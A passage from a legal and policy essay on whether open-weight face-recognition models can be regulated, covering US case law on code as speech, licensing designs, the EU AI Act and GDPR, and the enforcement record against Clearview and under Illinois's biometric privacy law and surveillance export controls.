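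A trial judge agreed with Bernstein, and in 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeals panel did too, by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely and to check each other's work, much as mathematicians use equations. They took no position on object code, the version that a computer runs. The dissenting judge considered encryption code a tool, even if academics also shared it to show what they had built.

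The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein (2024) says in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the government settled, while a later court described the case as moot. Either way, the opinion has no legal force, even in the western states, although other judges still cite its reasoning.

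The broadest ruling that still stands came from the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three nearby states. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. In 2000 the court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, just as musicians use scores that most people can't read.

The Sixth Circuit also held that the government could regulate what the code does if the rule passed intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a rule must serve an important public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, without restricting much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which courts apply to rules aimed at particular topics or opinions, requires a compelling interest and a closer fit between the rule and that interest. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules passed intermediate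 scrutiny, so Junger's victory did not establish a right to publish without a licence.

### From DVD software to gun files

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, which includes New York, considered a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. Corley had posted both its source code and its object code online, and film studios sued him under a federal copyright law. The court distinguished code by its audience:

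- Instructions to a computer are never speech.
- Communication with an ordinary user of the program is sometimes speech.
- Communication with another programmer is speech, even in object code.

The court recognized Corley's code as communication between programmers but ruled against him. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock films. A court can therefore accept that code is speech and still let the government ban its distribution.

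The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania, took a narrower view of code as speech on 12 February 2026. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents digital instructions for 3D-printing a gun, and Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, challenged the law. In its opinion, reproduced in Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), the court distinguished expressive code, which conveys ideas to people, from purely functional code, which only makes a machine do something. The court said the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code.

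The court rejected the comparison with music because a written score does not carry out a task by itself. It also borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that a bank robbery does not become speech just because it would teach an onlooker a great deal about robbing banks.

Under the Third Circuit's test, judges consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it conveys, if anything. Defense Distributed had listed its file formats and asserted that every file had scientific, artistic and political value, but it had not explained what the individual files did or expressed, and it had turned down a chance to add those facts. The court therefore upheld the dismissal without deciding whether gun files can be speech.

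The Third and Sixth Circuits disagree about when a court should consider what code does. The Sixth Circuit treats source code as speech from the start and considers its function when deciding whether the restriction is justified. The Third Circuit first requires the publisher to show that the code is expressive. If the publisher fails, the government does not have to justify the restriction under the First Amendment.

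Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to resolve this disagreement. The petition reports that a federal judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test about two weeks after the ruling. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By early December, the justices had not decided whether to hear the case.

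### The argument over weights

Rozenshtein argues that weights are closer to object code than to source code. Anyone who knows a little of the programming language Python can follow the source code for a small model, but even an expert cannot tell what its weights mean by reading the numbers. People publish weights mainly so that computers can run them. Mark and Scher agree that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) similarly classifies releasing weights as conduct.

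Nobody can read a model's weights, but that does not settle whether they are protected, because nobody reads the raw data of a video game either. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a game for that reason, since a ban would violate the players' rights. The better argument against protecting weights is that publishers usually release them to supply a working tool, and that purpose counts against protection under the Third Circuit's test.

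Publishers can reply that weights are also research material. Scientists analyse them to learn how models work, and they need the same weights to check each other's findings. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a public comment warning that export controls on weights could hinder scientific dialogue. The *Corley* ruling supports the publishers' argument because it protected even object code when programmers used it to communicate. A laboratory that released weights with a study of how the model represents faces would have a stronger claim than a company that posted only the weights.

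Another argument for protection is that people use language models to write and to find information, and the First Amendment protects audiences as well as speakers. An article in Lawfare argues that language models are themselves a form of "pure speech", so restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies on the right to information and on editorial control, a publisher's right to choose what to publish.

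Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* objects that a chatbot can express an opinion that neither its user nor anyone at the company holds, so its answer is hard to describe as a message from one person to another. The article still accepts that the First Amendment could limit some laws on weights.

Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect text that people create with a language model, treating it as the user's own speech. Rozenshtein doubts that this would give users a right to the weights, since most users rely on hosted models. His argument is weaker for someone like Gladstein's dissident, who cannot safely use a hosted model, and for anyone who might suddenly lose access, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

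### Face recognition and other people's privacy

The argument from users' speech hardly applies to a specialised face-recognition model, because it only compares faces. Its developer could still argue that a match is information and that information is speech. The Supreme Court remarked in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and sharing information is speech, but the Third Circuit gave this remark little weight because the decision did not depend on it. The Court had struck down limits on selling doctors' prescription records because the state wanted to suppress particular marketing messages.

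The government defended the encryption rules on grounds of national security, but it would defend a restriction on these models as a way to protect people who appear in photographs. *Corley* is the closer precedent, because the copyright law in that case protected film companies from a tool that strangers could download. A court that considers copyright important enough to justify such a restriction would probably think the same about protecting people from stalkers.

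Privacy does not always prevail over speech. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected the broadcast of an illegally recorded telephone call between union leaders about a public issue. Someone who uses a model to identify a masked officer who had shot someone, and then publishes the officer's name, could make a similar claim. A stalker who uses the model to search for a woman's address publishes nothing and has no such claim, but a ban on the model would affect both users.

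A broad ban could fail even under intermediate scrutiny, because banning every face recognition model would block many harmless uses, such as unlocking phones and helping to blur bystanders in videos. A publisher could also argue that a ban on new releases would protect few people while similar models remain online and PimEyes sells face searches.

A lawsuit in Minnesota may show how judges treat restrictions on AI tools that harm third parties. The state banned "nudification" technology, which alters photographs to make people appear undressed, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick and Gellis (2026), in *strict scrutiny*, condemn the tools but call the law far too broad. The makers of these tools have a better claim to be producing speech than the developer of a face-matching model, because the tools create pictures.

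### Separating the paper, code, weights and gallery

A developer might publish a research paper, source code and weights together, while someone else supplies the gallery. Courts could treat each differently.

| Item | Likely First Amendment status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Strongly protected | People write and read it to exchange ideas |
| Source code | Often protected, but the government may restrict what it does | Programmers can read it, and computers can run it |
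| Weights of a face-recognition model | Unsettled, with a fairly weak claim | People mainly use them to run the model |
| Gallery of names and faces | Unsettled | It contains facts about people, but a search system uses it as data |

The protection for papers and code would limit the effect of a control on face-recognition weights. Someone with the paper, the code and enough labelled pictures could train a new model on a good home computer. Few people could train the largest general-purpose models, so a control on their weights would be harder to get around.

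*Sorrell* suggests that legislators regulating galleries should avoid singling out disfavoured speakers. A law that let companies search a gallery but barred their critics from doing so would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, while a general limit on collecting face data would be easier to defend.

### How a licensing law could survive

The legal test also depends on the kind of prior restraint. To ban the publication of research outright, the government would have to prove that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to prove this in 1971, when it tried to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department study. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

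A licensing system has a better chance because it allows publication once the applicant meets certain conditions. If weights count as speech, Mark and Scher say the system would need:

- clear criteria for approving or refusing a licence
- prompt decisions
- a right to challenge a refusal in court
- a duty on the government to justify each refusal

The State Department's encryption licensing, with its broad grounds for refusal, lacked at least the first three. A law on identification models could set a measurable limit, such as a cap on how often a model recognises the right face at a fixed rate of false matches. A vague standard such as "a threat to privacy" would let officials block models for political reasons.

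Prompt decisions are harder to reconcile with careful testing. The 30-day reviews in the 2000 encryption rules might be too short for testers to find out what an open-weight model can do after fine-tuning, and nobody could recall the model if the testers missed something. Congress could require developers to submit test results with their applications so that officials would not have to start testing from scratch.

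Courts may require fewer safeguards if a rule is content-neutral, meaning it applies regardless of the ideas expressed. Safety tests for chatbots may not be content-neutral, because testers judge what the model writes. A test that counts correct face matches would be easier to defend as neutral. Since nobody knows how courts will classify weights, Vagle recommends designing the law as if the First Amendment applied, as do Mark and Scher. Mark and Scher also think regulators would need a new act of Congress to create such a system.

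All of this concerns American law. The First Amendment does not restrain other governments, and their countries have their own rules on free expression and privacy. But it could affect American restrictions on foreign models, because it also protects people's right to receive speech from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post. An American could cite that ruling to challenge a ban on downloading Chinese weights, but would still have to persuade a court that the weights are speech.

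## Whether rules on use can replace rules on release

In the 1990s, punishing people who used encryption to commit crimes, instead of restricting encryption itself, would have required little new law, because drug trafficking, terrorism and the other acts the FBI feared were already illegal. This approach is harder to apply to AI models that identify people, because finding out a stranger's name from a photograph is legal in many places.

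### What would have to become a crime

American stalking laws generally require repeated conduct that frightens or seriously distresses the victim. A single secret search that reveals a woman's address may not frighten or distress her until the searcher acts on it. Laws against doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to expose them to harm) do not cover a searcher who publishes nothing.

In Britain, identifying people can itself be a crime. Section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people in records that an organisation has stripped of identifying details, unless that organisation consents. Defences include preventing crime and journalism in the public interest. A person who matched names to a hospital's anonymised records could be guilty. The offence probably does not cover identifying a stranger by their face in the street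 or a writer who chose a pseudonym, because no organisation removed their names.

A broader offence would need exceptions for people looking for a missing child, victims trying to learn who attacked them, and reporters naming an officer who shot someone. Legislators could instead require an intent to harass or threaten. That would spare most harmless searches, but prosecutors would have to prove the searcher's intent. The offence might also not cover an employer who unmasks a job applicant's pseudonymous account out of curiosity and then hires someone else.

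### The European Union's bans

The EU's AI Act bans two practices involving face recognition. One is using AI to build or expand a face-recognition database by untargeted scraping, which means copying images of faces in bulk from the internet or security-camera footage. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this ban covers a step before recognition and leaves out some "targeted" scraping. A stalker who collects pictures of one woman would probably not violate the ban.

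The other ban covers live face recognition by police in public places. Police may still use it to find missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need a national law that allows it and approval from a court or independent authority, although in an emergency they can start first and have approval follow within a day.

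The ban does not cover searches of recorded video, so police could still identify protesters from footage and visit them at home the next day. The act sets weaker conditions for such searches, as part of its rules for "high-risk" systems. Legislators have postponed those rules until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The act does not apply to systems used only for national security.

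The act exempts many AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but the exemption does not cover banned practices or high-risk systems. A company therefore cannot make bulk face scraping lawful by publishing its software. However, the act does not ban publishing a model that compares faces, and it treats a model as a component of a system. A developer who publishes a complete face-search program may have to meet the high-risk rules from December 2027, while one who publishes only the weights may not have to.

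The EU AI Act also applies to developers outside Europe who put a system on the EU market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. But its duties for users do not apply to individuals using a system for a "purely personal non-professional activity", which would cover much of what people do with an open-weight model at home.

It is too early to judge the bans by their results. They have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities responsible, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points included eight of the 27, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

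European data-protection law is older and broader. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an ordinary photograph is not biometric data, but the vector that software extracts from it to identify someone is. Vlačihová explains in *60 miliard tváří* that the GDPR forbids processing such data unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent, and that Clearview meets none of them. The GDPR also covers companies outside Europe that monitor the behaviour of people there.

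The GDPR exempts "purely personal or household" activity too, but the EU's highest court has read this exemption narrowly. It held in 2003 that the exemption did not cover a woman who posted details about her colleagues on a public web page, and in 2014 that it did not cover a home security camera that filmed the street. A person who scraped thousands of faces might therefore be breaking the law, but the rulings don't settle whether someone who searched a few saved photographs would be.

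### Fines that Clearview did not pay

Clearview is a good test of these rules because European regulators agreed that it had broken them. The table lists their main penalties.

| Country | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France | €20 million in 2022, then €5.2 million for not complying | Unpaid as of April 2025 |
| Italy | €20 million in 2022 | Unpaid as of April 2025 |
| Greece | €20 million in 2022 | Unpaid as of April 2025 |
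| Netherlands | €30.5 million in 2024 | Unpaid as of April 2025 |
| Britain | £7.5 million in 2022 | Still in court in October 2026 |

Clearview's euro fines total €95.7 million. The company had paid none of them when reporters investigated in April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). It has no offices or assets in the EU, and no treaty obliges the United States to collect European fines. Greece sent its penalty notice through its consulate in New York, but nobody from Clearview came to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator had never expected payment and had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company.

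Regulators also ordered Clearview to delete Europeans' data. Ton-That, its co-founder, replied that the company could not delete French residents' data because nobody can tell from a public photo whether a person is French. The gallery kept growing: Clearview advertised more than 50 billion photos when the Dutch regulator fined it in September 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and Vlačihová puts the total at over 60 billion by May 2025. Austria's regulator imposed no fine and ordered Clearview to delete only the complainant's data, according to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*.

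The main question in the British case has been whether the regulator had any power over Clearview. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that it did not, partly because Clearview served foreign police and government agencies. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). Clearview appealed again, and a three-day hearing began on 19 October 2026 (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). The company argues that it does not monitor anyone's behaviour. It also says a deletion order could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026), so it evidently takes this case more seriously than the fines it ignored.

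Some regulators have turned to people they can reach, including Clearview's users and directors. Sweden's regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview. The Dutch regulator warned companies that they could face heavy fines for working with Clearview and began to examine whether its directors were personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group NOYB filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. The risk of arrest when visiting Europe may deter directors who can ignore a fine on the company.

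### What Illinois achieved

A US state law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, did more to change Clearview's business. It requires private companies and individuals to get written consent before they collect someone's face geometry or fingerprints. Victims can sue without waiting for a regulator. They can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, and a court can order the violations to stop.

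The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under this act and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently barred the company from giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois law. It also barred sales to Illinois police for five years and let the state's residents opt out of search results. Clearview's customers have since been government agencies and their contractors.

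The money was harder to get. Suppose Clearview had negligently violated the act once for each of 225,000 people:

225,000 × $1,000 = $225 million

That was the estimated value of the whole company in January 2024, and Illinois has more than 12 million residents. A mediator attested that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. Lawyers for people in the database therefore negotiated a settlement that gave them the equivalent of a 23 percent stake in the company:

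0.23 × $225 million = $51.75 million

If Clearview was not sold or listed on a stock exchange, a court-appointed settlement master could instead demand 17 percent of its revenue since the settlement's approval. Each Illinois resident in the database would get ten shares of the settlement, each resident of California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else in the country would get one. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

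A federal appeals court threw out the Clearview AI settlement on 13 July 2026 because nobody had separately represented the people who would get only one share. Hamilton (2026), writing for the court in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, still found it acceptable that the settlement set no new limits and paid victims with a stake in the company. Two objectors had argued that such a stake would tie the victims' compensation to the growth of the business that had harmed them. Hamilton answered that they had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. The law may therefore be unable to punish the collection of most Americans' faces.

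Clearview was still operating in autumn 2026. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs wanted six accounts for missing-person investigations. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the company had also built a prototype that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates.

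The Illinois act worked better than the European fines because Clearview was subject to American courts. But the act does not apply to state and local agencies or to contractors working for them, so it closed the private market to Clearview and left the company dependent on governments.

### A search at home

All these cases began because somebody learned what Clearview was doing. A person who runs an open-weight model at home has no customers, investors or public website to attract attention.

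Suppose a new law set a $5,000 fine for an unlawful face search. If a hosted service kept records and the authorities caught one offender in 50, the average penalty per offender would be:

$5,000 ÷ 50 = $100

If they caught only one home user in 10,000, it would be:

$5,000 ÷ 10,000 = $0.50

Legislators would have to raise the fine to $1 million to restore the $100 average. Few stalkers could pay that much, and few judges would impose it for one search. These detection rates are invented, but any realistic figures would lead to the same problem.

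Some evidence of misuse would survive, since police could find the model and the photographs on a computer seized after an arrest for stalking. Courts could then treat the use of the model as a reason for a longer sentence, much as the National Research Council suggested doing with encryption. A home user who has a model search the web for clues also leaves records with the search company, and someone who scrapes a large gallery may attract the websites' attention. Running a vision-language model at home to work out where a saved photograph was taken leaves no such trail.

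Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse of open-weight models after release. The code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, which is closer to a rule on release than a rule on use.

### Export rules for surveillance goods

Governments tried to restrict software exports again after the encryption controls. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of military and dual-use goods, added two kinds of surveillance technology. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) traces the additions to reports that oppressive governments were using such technology on their own people. The additions are a closer precedent for identification models than the encryption controls are, because surveillance technology and identification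 models are both tools that one person uses on another.

One addition covered systems that monitor traffic on a national internet network, search it for particular people and map their contacts. The other covered products that create, deliver or control "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to extract data or run an outsider's commands. Governments meant the second addition to cover spyware. It also covered technical information for developing intrusion software.

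Security researchers protested when the US Commerce Department proposed rules for the new controls in 2015. They need working attack code to show that a flaw is real, and they routinely send it to colleagues and companies abroad. They feared the rules would require a licence to report a flaw to the people who could fix it. That year HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. The dispute resembled the earlier one over encryption researchers' "technical data". Ruohonen and Kimppa criticise governments for agreeing to the additions without much public debate.

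The department did not adopt its proposal. In 2017, the Wassenaar countries exempted information shared to report flaws or respond to attacks and narrowed the wording on control software. The United States issued its own rule in 2021, with further exceptions for defensive work. Regulators took eight years to correct the worst of the overreach.

Under a 2021 EU regulation on dual-use exports, authorities can require a licence for a cyber-surveillance product that is on no control list if it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that discovers such a use through its own checks must notify the authorities. The test depends on the buyer and the likely use, so authorities can treat a sale to a hospital differently from a sale to a secret police force. Under the Commission's 2024 guidelines, face recognition can count as cyber-surveillance in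 some circumstances, such as when a buyer could use it to analyse stored video, but not automatically.

The evidence that these rules work consists mostly of individual cases, and nobody has measured how many sales the rules have deterred. Italy withdrew the spyware company Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. In 2023, after the spyware company FinFisher had become insolvent, German prosecutors charged four of its former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But *The New York Times* reported that Greece had licensed exports of the Predator spyware to Madagascar in November 2021, two months after the EU's human-rights test took effect.

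Enforcement varies because each Wassenaar country applies the lists at its own discretion and none can veto another's exports. China and Israel, both major suppliers of surveillance technology, were outside the group when Ruohonen and Kimppa wrote.

The rules also depend on there being a seller. An official can examine a contract with a foreign police force, but a developer who publishes a model's weights has no contracts and does not know who downloads the weights. The Wassenaar lists exempt software that is "in the public domain", meaning that anyone may pass it on. Khlaaf and colleagues describe a similar gap in the United States, where restrictions on sending bulk personal data to rival countries do not cover AI models trained on such data.

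### Users, galleries, services and governments

A legislature that left model releases alone could regulate four other targets.

| Target | What a rule can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Stalking, harassment and discrimination that come to light | Secret searches |
| Galleries | Bulk collection by companies | Small collections, existing copies and state records |
| Search services | Cheap searches for any paying customer | Services hidden abroad and models run at home |
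| Governments | Police searches, if courts can review them | National security agencies and states without independent courts |

Only rules on users directly forbid the private searches that open weights make easier, and these rules are usually enforced after the harm has happened. Rules on galleries mainly make it harder to search for strangers among millions of people.

Rules on search services would probably prevent the most harm today, because people can use services such as PimEyes without technical skill. But like the fines on Clearview, these rules would be hard to enforce. Privacy experts told Solomon that PimEyes is probably registered in Belize, and reporters found other face-search sites that take cryptocurrency and hide their owners. If governments did close these services, some customers would switch to open models, and a rule on release would then matter more.

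State surveillance requires separate rules, because many police forces already have face search, and both the Illinois act and the AI Act leave large exceptions for governments. Police could be required to get a warrant before searching a face gallery, as they generally must for a phone's location history. The rule would apply equally whether they used Clearview, an open-weight model or software they had written themselves. It would help only in countries where courts can enforce it, so it would not protect the protesters in Moscow.
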